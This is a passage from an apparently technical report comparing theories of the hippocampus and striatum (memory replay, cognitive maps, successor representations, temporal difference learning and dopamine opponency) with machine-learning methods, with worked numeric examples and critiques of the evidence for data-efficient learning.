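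The update rule is also the formula for attention, the central operation in transformers, the networks behind most language models. For each token, attention computes a query, compares it with a key for every token in the input, and returns an average of the tokens' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The two formulas are identical when β is 1 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions and learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) gives the simplest case, a single attention head with no learned matrices.

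This equivalence follows from algebra alone. It means that a standard transformer already performs something like hippocampal recall on its own input, although it keeps nothing once the input is gone. To improve on ordinary attention, a memory module added to a language model must therefore offer more than recall by similarity.

Softmax recall is less suited to storing single events because it retrieves patterns only approximately and can settle on a mixture of several memories, according to *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024). The paper describes variants that retrieve patterns exactly and keep the exponential capacity. Blending memories does less harm when the aim is to generalise, and Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention heads in the early layers of transformers mostly average over everything in the input.

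The memory can also be added to other networks as a layer. On a collection of small classification tasks, where deep learning usually does poorly, networks with this layer outperformed the other machine-learning methods tested. This experimental result suggests that stored patterns can help when data are scarce, though none of the theorems imply this.

### Storing a memory in one step

A classical Hopfield network needs finely graded weights, which real synapses may not have. Wu and Maass (2025) modelled a memory with weights of only 0 or 1, using behavioural time-scale plasticity, the process by which a single plateau potential can give a neuron a place field. In their model, each event triggers plateau potentials in a small random set of neurons. Only the connections from currently active inputs to those neurons can flip, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. After one presentation, part of the original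 input will bring back much the same response.

The flipping also pushes similar memories apart, because a later event can switch off a connection that an earlier, similar one switched on. People's memories of similar items show a comparable repulsion. Wu and Maass support the model with mathematical analysis and simulations of recall, but these don't address how much data a machine needs to learn a task.

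*Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity* (Raju, 2026) compared hippocampal recordings from chickadees, which hide food and remember thousands of hiding places, with recordings from zebra finches, which do not store food. Nearby places evoked similar activity and distant places evoked different activity more consistently in chickadees than in finches. Raju then simulated 500 neurons storing 100 locations. The error was 0.26 when the activity preserved the layout of the space and 0.99 when it was unstructured, on a scale where chance is 1.

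The evidence for the title's "phase transition" is weak. In the simulation, the error fell smoothly as the structure increased, and the finch data come from eight sessions with a median of six neurons. The simulation also measured errors by distance, so confusing a place with its neighbour added little to the error. This measure favours a code that represents neighbouring places similarly, whereas pattern separation represents them differently. Which code holds more memories therefore depends on whether recalling a nearby place is accurate enough.

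### Replay as the bridge

Replay connects the two systems. In the two-weight case, a fast store that holds the first example can present it again while the network learns the second. The network then reaches the weights (0, 1) even though each example occurred only once in the outside world. It still makes as many weight changes as before, so replay uses computation in place of new data.

Replay also doesn't have to match how often events happen in real life. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of a child who knows many friendly dogs and then meets an aggressive one. One event among hundreds would barely change a slow learner, but the hippocampus could mark it as important and replay it more often. They suggest that post-traumatic stress disorder may be a runaway form of this process.

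The order of replay matters too. Suppose an agent has walked once through the corridor of three rooms and found the reward of 1 in room C. Its estimates for A and B are still 0. If it replays the step from B to C first, B's estimate rises to its true value of 0.9, and replaying the step from A to B then raises A's to 0.81. In the opposite order, A's estimate stays at 0 after both replays, because the agent updated it while B's estimate was still 0.

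In theory, the best memory to replay next is the one that adds most to future reward. That increase is the product of two terms:

priority = gain × need

The gain is the extra reward the agent can expect on each visit to a situation because replay has improved its choice there. The need is the number of times the agent expects to be in that situation, with later visits counting for less. A replay that changes no choice has no gain, so the corridor example must include a choice. Suppose A and B each have a second door that ends the walk without reward, and the agent at first picks between the doors at random.

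Replaying the step from B to C teaches the agent to go on to C, which raises its expected reward in B from 0.45 to 0.9, a gain of 0.45. On the next walk the agent has an even chance of reaching B, one step after the start, so the need is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the priority is about 0.2. Replaying the step from A to B has no gain yet. Once B has a value, replaying that step has a gain of 0.405 and a need of 1, since every walk begins in A. The rule therefore selects B first and then A, so replay runs backwards from the reward.

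This formula follows mathematically from the goal of maximising reward, but the evidence that it speeds up learning comes from simulations. On a simulated straight track and in a small simulated maze, an agent that replayed in order of priority learned faster than one that replayed at random or not at all. Its replay also ran forwards before a journey and backwards after a reward, much as replay does in rats. However, the agent had to calculate the benefit of every possible replay before choosing one, and the rule does not explain how a brain could do this with little computation.

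A network may also be able to generate replay without storing any episodes. Krishna and colleagues (2024) studied noisy recurrent networks trained to track a position from movements. They proved that, under certain assumptions, such a network's activity has the same statistics without input as it does during movement. *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay* (Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk, 2026) shows mathematically that one of these assumptions, that the statistics stay constant over time, fails even for simple journeys towards a goal. In its simulations, feedback that made replay more varied also slowed it down, and adding momentum to the network's activity sped it up again. These results don't establish whether a slow learner trained on such replay would need less data.

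### Acting on a single memory

An agent can also use a stored experience directly, by repeating what worked last time, which is called episodic control. After one walk through the corridor, the agent can record that a reward of 1 followed two steps after room A and store A's true value, 0.81. Temporal difference learning without replay needs three walks to reach that value with a learning rate of 1, because the value moves back only one room per walk. With a more typical learning rate of 0.1, it needs 52 walks to get within 10% of the true value.

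A planner uses its experience to build a model of what each action leads to, then searches the model for the best sequence of actions. With unlimited computation, this makes the best possible use of data. Lengyel and Dayan argued in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* that copying one remembered success can still be better. They reasoned that real planners make errors because searching through many branching possibilities overloads working memory, and that these errors do the most harm when data are few.

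When a planner has little experience, its estimates for different actions lie close together, so a small error can reverse their order. Suppose each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If two actions appear to differ by 2 points, the errors make the planner choose the worse one about 8% of the time. If they appear to differ by 0.1, this happens about 47% of the time. An agent that repeats a remembered sequence does no search and so avoids these errors.

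Lengyel and Dayan tested this in simulated decision trees, where each action led at random to one of several further choices, until the sequence ended in a reward. Their episodic agent stored any sequence of actions that earned more reward than its initial estimate. When it reached a familiar situation, it repeated the most rewarding sequence it had stored from there. Early in learning, it earned more than a planner that made computational errors, and its lead lasted longer in trees with more branches. With more experience, the planner overtook the episodic agent, which hardly improved.

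The result comes from a simulation. The paper includes a mathematical analysis of the planners but not of episodic control. The size of the planner's errors was also set by hand, and a planner without errors outperformed episodic control throughout. The advantage of episodic control therefore depends on how hard planning is for the learner, and a machine with ample computing power may gain less from it than an animal would.

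An agent that remembers only its best walk also overestimates values when rewards depend on chance. If room C gave its reward on only half of the walks, the true value of A would be 0.405, but the agent would go on using 0.81.

### When replay does harm

Noise in experience also limits what the slow learner should take from the fast one. Suppose the correct answer always equals the second input, so the right weights are again (0, 1). The network has two examples. The first is (1, 1), with the answer 1. The second is (1, 0.9), whose answer should be 0.9 but was recorded as 1 because of noise. The only weights that fit both records exactly are (1, 0), which make the answer equal to the first input. With these weights, the network answers 0 instead of 1 when the input is (0, 1).

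With enough replay, the network will reach exactly those weights. Gradient descent from zero first reaches about (0.52, 0.50), which gives 0.5 for the new input (0, 1). Hundreds of further repetitions improve the fit to the two records but make the answer for the new input worse. The network would thus learn the wrong rule even from a perfect memory of the two events.

Sun and colleagues (2023) used a model with three parts: a "teacher" that produces experiences, a "notebook" that stores them like a hippocampus, and a "student" that learns from the notebook's replay like a neocortex. When the teacher was fully predictable, more replay kept improving the student's answers to new cases. When the teacher was noisy, more replay kept improving the student's memory of past cases but eventually made its answers to new cases worse. The researchers derived these learning curves mathematically for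 simple linear networks and supported them with simulations.

One proposal is that the brain should consolidate a memory only as far as doing so helps it generalise, and leave the unpredictable details in the hippocampus. In the original theory, by contrast, any memory could eventually become independent of the hippocampus. The proposal also fits evidence, mentioned by Kumaran and colleagues, that some detailed memories continue to depend on the hippocampus however old they are. But to apply the rule, a learner has to judge how predictable its experience is before it has seen much of it, and the proposal does not specify how a brain would do this.

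## The theory of the hippocampus as a map

An agent that can only repeat the best route it remembers has to start over when the reward moves. If it also knows how the rooms connect, it can work out a new route. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman called this knowledge a cognitive map. He and Charles Honzik had earlier let rats wander for ten days through a maze with no food in it. When they put food at the exit on the eleventh day, the rats' errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there from the start. The rats had apparently learned the maze already and only needed to find out where the food was.

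The discovery of place cells in 1971 led many neuroscientists to look in the hippocampus for a map of the animal's surroundings. If the hippocampus holds such a map, an animal learns the structure of a place once and then needs less experience for every later task there. How much less depends on what the map contains.

### The successor representation

Dayan (1993) described a map in the form of a table. For each state, the successor representation lists how often the agent can expect to visit every state from there on, with later visits counting for less. It can be built from T, a table of single steps. In the corridor of three rooms, T's row for A has a 1 under B and zeros elsewhere, because A always leads to B. Multiplying T by itself gives the table for two steps. Adding up the tables for all numbers of steps, with the discount γ applied once per step, gives the successor representation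 M:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

I has 1s on its diagonal and counts the present visit. The last form follows in the same way as 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x) does for ordinary numbers. With a discount of 0.9, M is:

| Starting room | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent gets the value of every room by multiplying this table by the list of rewards:

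values = M × rewards

With the reward of 1 in room C, the value of A is 0.81, as before. If the reward moves to B, the same row gives A a value of 0.9 as soon as the agent knows about the move. A temporal difference learner with a learning rate of 1 and no replay would need three more walks, and its estimates for A after each would be 0.81, 1.71 and 0.9. It overshoots on the second walk because B's estimate briefly combines the new reward with the old value of C.

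The agent can learn M by temporal difference learning too, counting visits instead of rewards. Filling in the row for A then takes three walks, as many as learning A's value directly, so the map doesn't reduce the number of walks needed for the first task. The map also takes more memory, since 100 rooms need 10,000 entries instead of 100 values.

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) proposed that place cells encode this table. The cell for room C would fire most strongly in C, slightly less in B and less still in A, so its place field would stretch backwards along the route. Place fields do stretch this way in rats that repeatedly run a track in one direction. They also broke the table down into its main mathematical components and found repeating patterns similar to those of grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at many spots arranged in a regular triangular pattern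 across the floor. Stoewer, Schilling and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network based formation of cognitive maps of semantic spaces*, extended the idea beyond physical space, training a network to map 32 animal species by their features.

A deep network can also learn to predict future states without storing a table. The Decoder's *AI study sheds new light on the role of the hippocampus* describes how researchers at Columbia University and Google DeepMind gave a reinforcement learning network this prediction as an extra task. The network needed fewer training iterations than networks without the task. Predicting further ahead also helped it adapt to new goals in similar environments.

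### When the routes change

The successor representation stores the results of whole journeys, so a change to a single step can leave its predictions for earlier states out of date. Suppose the reward is back in C, but the door between B and C is now locked. An agent placed in B finds the door locked and corrects its row for B. Its row for A still predicts 0.81 visits to C, so A keeps a value of 0.81 when the true value is now 0. The agent has to walk from A again to correct that row. A planner that stores T would change one entry and recalculate everything else.

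The table also depends on the agent's habits. If the agent has always walked straight through the corridor, the table's row for A has a zero for a cupboard next to A. If the reward then moves to the cupboard, the table gives A a value of 0, even though the reward is one step away.

People show a milder form of the first weakness. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted their choices better when rewards changed than when the routes to them changed, though they adjusted somewhat in both cases. This suggests that people combine something like a successor representation with step-by-step planning.

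### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

A table of visits to the rooms of one building doesn't help in another, but some rules hold in every building. For example, taking one step north, east, south and then west leads back to the start. In *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) designed a network that learns such rules separately from the contents of any particular place. They named it after Tolman and after Howard Eichenbaum, who studied how the hippocampus relates memories to each other.

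The machine uses a location code, g, which corresponds to the grid cells, and a code for what it senses, x. At each move it goes through four steps:

1. It updates its location with the weights for the action it has taken: new g = f(g × W_action), where f is a fixed function.
2. It uses the new g as a cue to recall what it sensed at that location before, and predicts that it will sense the same again.
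3. It checks the prediction against what it senses. If this matches a memory, it uses the remembered location to correct g, because small errors in g build up over a long walk.
4. It multiplies every element of g by every element of x and stores the result in a Hopfield-like memory, in a single exposure.

Suppose the machine starts at a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If g were a pair of coordinates, these places would be (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). A step west from the pig leads to (0, 0), so the machine predicts the cat, although it has never taken that step. In practice, the machine has to learn its own code in place of these coordinates, one that returns to the same value whenever a path returns to the same place. It does this by backpropagation over many environments, and it uses a separate fast memory in each one.

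In one example with a hexagonal layout, 18 steps that reach every place are enough to infer all 42 links between neighbours. The saving can be much larger in other structures, such as a ranking of 100 items, where 99 comparisons between neighbours are enough to infer the order of all 4,950 pairs.

Whittington and colleagues tested the machine on rankings, family trees and grids of 61 to 127 places. Early in training, it needed many visits to a place to predict what it would find there. After enough training on other environments, it predicted this correctly on its second visit, even when it arrived by a new route. The data efficiency therefore comes from meta-learning, which is slow training across many tasks that makes new ones quick to learn. The new environment has to share its structure with the old ones.

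The model predicts that each place cell keeps its relation to the grid cells when an animal enters a new environment, even though the place cells' preferred spots appear to move at random. Recordings from rats and mice support this prediction. For each pair of a place cell and a grid cell, the researchers measured how active the grid cell was at the place cell's preferred spot in two environments. The correlations between environments were 0.32 and 0.27 in two sets of recordings, compared with 0.31 in the model. This is modest evidence about the brain, and it doesn't measure how much data a machine saves.

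### Its transformer version

The machine's memory works much like attention, so its inventors could rewrite it as a modified transformer. In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021), they made three changes to the usual design. Queries and keys depend only on location, and values only on what the agent senses. The network can attend only to earlier moments. Finally, the position code, which in an ordinary transformer marks a token's place in the sequence, is updated by the agent's actions, as in the first step above. Recall then becomes

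recalled content = softmax(e Eᵀ / √d) X

where e is the present location code, E holds the earlier location codes, X holds what the agent sensed at each of them, and d is the number of dimensions. The original machine uses the same formula without softmax, provided that recall takes a single step and that no memory has extra weight. The two are therefore close relatives but not identical.

The transformer version learned from far fewer samples than the original. Whittington and colleagues caution that they had not optimised the original's code, so the comparison is not fair. Both versions contain the same idea from the brain, so the result cannot show that this idea helps a model learn from less data than an ordinary transformer needs.

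*MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) made that comparison. The original machine and its transformer version are given the set of possible actions in advance and update their location one step at a time, which is slow on long sequences. A MapFormer converts each token into a rotation and adds up the angles, so a step north and a step south cancel out. It can add up the angles for a whole sequence in parallel. The researchers trained it on walks through a grid without labelling which tokens were actions and which were observations. It learned to assign rotations to actions and almost no rotation to observations.

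One-layer MapFormers predicted almost perfectly what was at a place they had visited before, even on walks that were twice as long as those in training and had more empty places. A four-layer transformer with a standard position code was right 82% of the time on walks like those in training and 68% of the time on the longer ones. The advantage was much smaller on web text. After training on about 100 billion tokens, a MapFormer had a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) of 18.79, less than 2% below the standard network's 19.14. A preliminary grammar test showed no clear gain. Either ordinary text has less of this kind of structure than a grid, or standard transformers already learn most of it.

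### Clone-structured graphs

Different places often look the same. An agent in one of many identical corridors has to infer where it is, a hidden state, from what came before. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that does this by giving each observation several copies, or clones.

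Suppose an agent sees red, then grey, then blue on one walk, and green, then grey, then yellow on another. With a single state for grey, it would expect blue and yellow equally often after grey, whichever colour came first. With two clones of the grey state, one can link red to blue and the other green to yellow. To find these links, the program starts with random links between clones. It calculates how likely each clone was at every moment, re-estimates the links from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the links stop changing.

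In the simplest test, a room had 48 places but only four colours. The program recovered the layout from a random walk of 50,000 steps, without information about what its actions meant. That is about 1,000 visits per place, so the first map took a lot of data. In a second room with the same layout but different colours, the program kept its links and only had to learn which colour belonged to which clone. It had learned the whole room once it had visited every place, and before then it could already plan a shortcut through places it had not seen.

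The program also learned two overlapping rooms from separate walks and joined them into one map, which let it plan routes between parts it had never visited on the same walk. In another test, it moved among five rooms that contained the same 25 observations in different arrangements. It formed separate maps without being told which room it was in or when it changed rooms. George and colleagues found that the successor representation, calculated from observations alone, did not reveal the groups of connected places in a similar problem.

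These results are direct evidence that a raw sequence can contain enough information to recover a hidden map. But the method works less well when there are few landmarks. In empty rooms whose only distinctive features were near the walls, it learned the map of a room of 6 by 8 places but confused some places in the middle of a room of 9 by 11. *Latent representations in hippocampal network model co-evolve with behavioral exploration* adds that the modeller has to choose the number of clones in advance, and that the learning rule is hard to match to known processes in the hippocampus.

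### A scaffold for memories

A map can also help store events unrelated to space. Chandra and colleagues (2025) proposed a model called Vector-HaSH, which creates slots for memories before there is anything to remember. It relies on grid cells forming modules, each with its own spacing. Suppose three modules repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps along a line. Together they need only 12 units, but their combined pattern repeats only every 60 steps. On a flat surface, the same three modules need 50 units and give 3,600 combinations.

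Fixed random connections turn each combination into a pattern of activity in the model's hippocampus, and return connections pull a damaged pattern back to the nearest valid combination. These patterns form a scaffold that stays the same whatever the model remembers. To store an experience, the model links its content to one combination. A classical Hopfield network loses nearly everything when it stores too many memories, but in Vector-HaSH the scaffold stays intact and the recalled details fade gradually. The model stores a sequence of events as a route across the scaffold, so at each point it needs to remember only the direction of the next step, not the whole next scene.

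In simulations, Chandra and colleagues tested the model on recalling separate items, learning several rooms in turn without overwriting the earlier ones, and remembering long sequences. They also used it to explain the "memory palace", in which people remember a list by imagining its items along a familiar route. The tests measure how much the memory can hold and how well it retains what it stores. A large memory that stores experiences after one exposure could supply them for replay, but the simulations do not show that a learner with this scaffold masters a skill from fewer examples.

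### Planning by direction

With a suitable map, an agent can plan without searching through possible routes. Stöckl, Yang and Maass (2024), in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*, trained a network to give each observation a position and each action a shift, so that

next position ≈ present position + shift of the action

To choose an action, the network compares its shift with the direction of the goal:

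usefulness = (goal position − present position) · shift

Suppose the goal on a flat map is two steps to the right and one up, a difference of (2, 1). Moving right (1, 0) scores 2, moving up (0, 1) scores 1, and moving left (−1, 0) scores −2. The agent moves right, then recalculates. The agent needs no new training if the goal changes.

The researchers tested the planner on a random network of 32 points, which it had explored on 200 walks of 32 steps. It reached its goals in 3.48 steps on average, compared with 3.40 for the shortest routes. In a small grid, it could plan the shortest routes after 22 walks of three steps each, even when some of those routes used links it had never tried. This clearly reduces the exploration needed, but only when every action has the same effect everywhere. In a random network, the planner has to try each link. The planner also had a distinct observation for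 each place and a separate module that indicated which actions were possible, both of which made the task easier.

Graz University of Technology (2026) announced another planner by Hui Lin, Yukun Yang, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues. It adds random sampling of possible next steps and breaks plans into reusable parts. The team tested it on navigation in two dimensions and in a higher-dimensional abstract space, and on assembling and taking apart a building-block silhouette. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Brain-Inspired AI Uses Cognitive Maps*, it can solve problems with states it has never encountered. The university emphasises the planner's low energy use rather than data efficiency, and Maass says the work is at an early stage.

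### The dispute over grid cells

Banino and colleagues (2018) reported that a recurrent network trained to track its position from speed and turning signals developed units resembling grid cells, and that these units improved navigation. They built the network into a reinforcement learning agent that searched for goals in simulated three-dimensional mazes. The agent outscored an expert human player and comparable agents without the grid network, and it took shortcuts when new ones opened. Silencing the most grid-like units hurt its performance more than silencing others.

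Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) disputed the first part of this account. They trained thousands of networks with different settings to track their position. Most learned to do so, but few developed grid cells. The grids depended on details such as the shape of the artificial place-cell signals that the networks had to reproduce, and some of the shapes that worked do not resemble real place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the modellers' choices had in effect built the grids in, so the networks could not explain why brains have them.

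Sorscher and colleagues (2022) replied that an existing mathematical theory predicts which settings produce grids, and that the networks had behaved as predicted. Schaeffer and colleagues maintained that choosing those settings still builds the result into the network. Both sides accept that grids appear only under particular conditions, but they disagree about whether we can learn anything about the brain from those conditions.

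The dispute does not change the agent's scores, but it weakens the case that grid cells explain them. If most networks can track their position without grid cells, the advantage may come from position tracking in general. The agent was also given its true position during training, as artificial place-cell signals, so it was not learning from unlabelled experience.

### From grids to images

Most of these simulations use worlds made of separate places and a small set of symbols that look identical each time. A camera almost never records the same image twice, so an agent in a real building must first decide which images show the same place. *A biologically interpretable cognitive architecture for online structuring of episodic memories* (Dzhivelikian and Panov, 2025) shows how hard this is even in a grid of 100 places with ten floor colours. Its program merges two groups of memories if they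 predict similar future observations. The merging is meant to identify which memories share a place, but it is reliable only when the groups are already large and each comes mostly from a single place.

Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of spatial representation in an actor-critic agent with hippocampus-inspired sequence generator*, used first-person images of a simulated maze. A network already trained on images reduced them to 16 signals, which were active only about 2.5% of the time, like cells in the dentate gyrus. Each signal then travelled along a chain of units modelled on field CA3, so the agent kept a trace of landmarks it had recently passed. For comparison, the researchers replaced the chains with an LSTM, a standard recurrent network that learns what to remember:

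| Input | Success with CA3-like chains | Success with LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse signals | 86% | 56% |
| Dense signals | 71% | 93% |

On this task, the hippocampal design helped only when the input was sparse. The best standard agent, an LSTM with dense signals, reached 80% success after an average of 136 million frames. The best brain-inspired agent, a CA3-like design with sparse signals, needed 174 million, although its runs varied widely.

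The CA3-like agent learned later tasks faster. It needed about 350 million frames to perform reliably in its first maze, 150 million in a new maze, and 50 million when only the reward moved. The theory of a reusable map predicts this order, but an LSTM may also transfer some of what it has learned, so these figures alone do not show that the hippocampal design caused the faster learning. Even the 50 million frames amount to about six million decisions, whereas Tolman's rats adjusted after finding food once or twice.

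## The theory of reward learning in the striatum and prefrontal cortex

An agent with a map still has to learn which places and actions are worth choosing. In the standard theory, the striatum learns this gradually from reward, with dopamine as the teaching signal. The striatum may also control what the prefrontal cortex keeps in memory. According to a newer theory, years of slow reward learning turn the prefrontal cortex into a second, much faster learning system.

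### The prediction error in the corridor

Temporal difference learning corrects an estimate of value at every step, using two formulas:

prediction error = reward + discount × value of the next state − value of the present state

new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

The first two terms of the error add up to a new estimate of the present state's value. If this is higher than the old estimate, the error is positive and the value rises.

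Suppose an agent walks through the corridor of three rooms with all its value estimates at 0, a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5. On the first walk, rooms A and B give no reward and lead to rooms with an estimated value of 0, so both errors are 0. The reward of 1 in C is unexpected, so the error there is 1 and C's value rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the error in B is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which raises B's value to 0.225. A's value doesn't change until the third walk, when the error in A is 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.20, and its value rises to about 0.10.

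| After walk | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Room A's value comes within 10% of its true value after nine walks. In a corridor of fifty rooms, the first room's value would stay at 0 for the first 49 walks and reach half its true value after 99 walks.

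These figures assume that the agent finds the reward on every walk. When rewards are sparse, most walks end without one. Until the agent finds its first reward, every prediction error is 0, so it learns nothing.

### Eligibility traces

The agent can learn faster by keeping a fading record of the rooms it has just left, known as an eligibility trace. A room's trace is 1 while the agent is in it. At each later step the agent multiplies the trace by the discount and by another number between 0 and 1, usually written λ. Every prediction error then changes the values of all recent rooms:

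change in a room's value = learning rate × prediction error × the room's trace

With λ = 1, A's trace is still 0.81 when the agent finds the reward in C. The error of 1 therefore raises A's value to 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405 on the first walk, which is half its true value. A's value comes within 10% of the true value after four walks instead of nine, and a longer corridor would take no more walks.

Long traces also let chance events change the values of earlier rooms. Suppose C gives a reward on only half of the walks, and the agent has learned that B is worth 0.45. It then enters B from a new room, D, on a walk when C gives no reward. Without traces, it raises D's value to about 0.20 because D leads to B. With λ = 1, the missing reward in C cancels that increase, so D's value is 0 at the end of the walk. The best λ therefore depends on how much chance affects the rewards.

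The striatum may have something like a short trace. In slices of mouse striatum, Yagishita and colleagues (2014) found that dopamine strengthened a connection only if it arrived within about two seconds of the connection being active. A trace of that length could link a reward to the movement just before it, but not to a decision made several minutes earlier.

### An actor and a critic

An agent also has to turn its values into choices. In an actor-critic design, the critic learns values and the actor learns how strongly to prefer each action. The critic's prediction error trains both.

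Suppose room B has a second door that ends the walk without reward. The critic has learned that C is worth 1, but the actor still picks between the doors at random, so B is worth 0.45. If the actor goes to C, the error on leaving B is 0.9 × 1 − 0.45 = +0.45, and its preference for that door grows. If it takes the other door, the error is 0 − 0.45 = −0.45, and its preference for that door shrinks. The actor gets this feedback immediately, although B never gives a reward. When rewards are sparse, a good critic can therefore save the actor much trial and error, but the critic must first learn its values slowly, as shown above.

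Many neuroscientists think the lower (ventral) part of the striatum acts as the critic and the upper (dorsal) part as the actor. O'Doherty and colleagues (2004) found support for this in brain scans. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction error whether or not people had a choice, while activity in the dorsal striatum followed it mainly when they did. The action prediction errors that Greenstreet and colleagues found in the tail of the striatum complicate this account, because they suggest that different parts of the striatum receive different teaching signals.

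Actor-critic algorithms have long been common in machine learning, so in this report an agent that uses one is an example of standard deep learning, and its results are not evidence for a new idea from the brain.

### Learning the spread of rewards

An average reward doesn't show how much rewards vary. A room that always gives a reward of 5 has the same average as a room that gives 0 or 10 with equal chance. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the probability of each possible total future reward. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced the deep-learning form of this method in 2017.

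A learner can track how much a reward varies by using several predictors that respond differently to positive and negative errors. Suppose an optimistic predictor takes steps three times as large after a positive error as after a negative one of the same size. In a room that gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, it settles around 7.5, where the upward and downward steps balance: 3 × (10 − 7.5) = 7.5. A pessimistic predictor with the opposite bias settles around 2.5. In a room that always gives 5, both settle at 5. The gap between the two predictions therefore shows how much the reward varies. Dabney and colleagues (2020) reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in this way, with the same middling reward increasing firing in some neurons and decreasing it in others.

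It is less obvious why distributional learning should save data, since the agent usually still chooses the action with the highest average. Lyle and colleagues (2019) proved that in many simple settings, where the agent keeps a table of values or a linear formula, a distributional learner behaves exactly like an ordinary one. Any advantage therefore most likely comes from how the extra predictions shape what a deep network learns about its input. Distributional agents have scored higher than ordinary ones on Atari games, but the mathematics does not guarantee this.

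### Go and no-go pathways

The striatum has two large groups of neurons that dopamine affects in opposite ways. Neurons with D1 receptors respond more strongly when dopamine rises, and they promote actions through the "direct" pathway. Neurons with D2 receptors respond more strongly when dopamine falls, and they suppress actions through the "indirect" pathway. Mikhael and Bogacz suggested in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* (2016) that the two groups together could encode both the average and the spread of rewards.

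Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, asked what an agent gains from such an arrangement. Their simulated agent, OpAL*, has a critic and two actors. It gives each action a "go" weight G, which stands for its benefits, and a "no-go" weight N, which stands for its costs. Both start at 1. In simplified form, the agent updates them as follows:

new G = G + learning rate × G × prediction error

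new N = N − learning rate × N × prediction error

Each change is proportional to the weight itself, so errors of the same sign compound. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, all weights start at 1, and two poor actions have brought only disappointments, each with an error of −1. After two disappointments, the better action has an N weight of 2.25 and a G weight of 0.25. After three, the worse action has an N weight of 3.375 and a G weight of 0.125. The difference in N is nine times the difference in G, so the no-go weights separate bad options much more clearly. The go weights have the same advantage among good options.

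The level of dopamine, ρ, determines which weights count for more:

preference = β × [(1 + ρ) × G − (1 − ρ) × N]

β sets how consistently the agent follows its preferences. With β = 1, the chance of choosing the better of the two poor actions is:

| Dopamine level | Difference in preference | Chance of choosing the better action |
|---|---|---|
| High (ρ = 1) | 0.25 | 56% |
| Balanced (ρ = 0) | 1.25 | 78% |
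| Low (ρ = −1) | 2.25 | 90% |

OpAL* keeps a running estimate of how often its choices are rewarded, regardless of which option it chooses. It lowers its dopamine level once this rate is fairly certain to be below one half, and raises it once the rate is fairly certain to be above.

Jaskir and Frank tested the agent on "bandit" problems, in which it repeatedly chooses among options that give a reward with fixed but unknown probabilities. The best option gave a reward 80% of the time in the rich setting and 30% in the poor setting, while the others did so 70% and 20% of the time. Ordinary value learners do worse in the poor setting because even the best option usually gives no reward. Each failure lowers the option's estimated value, often below that of an option they have hardly tried, so they keep switching until they have tried everything many times. In the rich setting, the estimate for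 a good option stays high, so they can stick with it.

OpAL* outperformed both a standard value learner called Q-learning and the upper confidence bound algorithm, which explores options it has tried little. Both of these algorithms had settings tuned to each problem. OpAL*'s advantage was largest in the poor setting with six options. It generally learned more slowly when Jaskir and Frank removed either the changing dopamine level or the compounding. The benefit of changing dopamine roughly doubled as the number of options in the poor setting rose from two to six. However, with only two poor options and 1,000 trials, the version without compounding did about as well as the full agent.

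In a 2024 paper, Rafal Bogacz's group found that OpAL* did much worse than several rivals, including the group's own model of the striatum. Hewson, Jaskir and Frank (2025), in *Many roads to minimizing regret*, traced this to how the group had set up OpAL*. For example, the group had tuned the other models more thoroughly and searched only a narrow range of β for OpAL*, which prevented it from exploring ten options properly. With corrected settings, OpAL* matched or outperformed the Bogacz model. But the best settings varied considerably between problems. When rewards varied continuously, changing the dopamine level made no difference, and the critic needed a starting estimate within the range of the rewards. Two of the three researchers who defended OpAL* had also designed it, so an independent comparison would be useful.

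Rewards are also less sparse in these simulations than in a game like Montezuma's Revenge. If an option gives a reward 20% of the time, the agent soon finds one, and it learns from each failure because it expected more. In a game where the agent has never found a reward and expects none, it learns nothing from failing. The simulations are good evidence that opponent pathways can help an agent choose among poor options, but they don't address how it would find a distant first reward.

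Neuroscientists also disagree about what the two pathways compute. *A Dual Role Hypothesis of the Cortico-Basal-Ganglia Pathways* discusses the benefit-and-cost account and another in which the pathways help calculate the temporal difference error.

### Deciding what to remember

The right choice often depends on something no longer in view. Suppose a person watches a stream of digits and letters and has to respond to X after A if the last digit was 1, but to Y after B if it was 2. The person must keep the digit in memory while still taking in each new letter, which a memory that always updates or never updates cannot do.

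In *Making working memory work* (2006), O'Reilly and Frank proposed that the striatum solves this problem by gating. In their model, the prefrontal cortex consists of many small groups of neurons, or stripes, each of which can keep one item active. For each stripe, the striatum decides whether to let in something new:

new content = gate × input + (1 − gate) × old content

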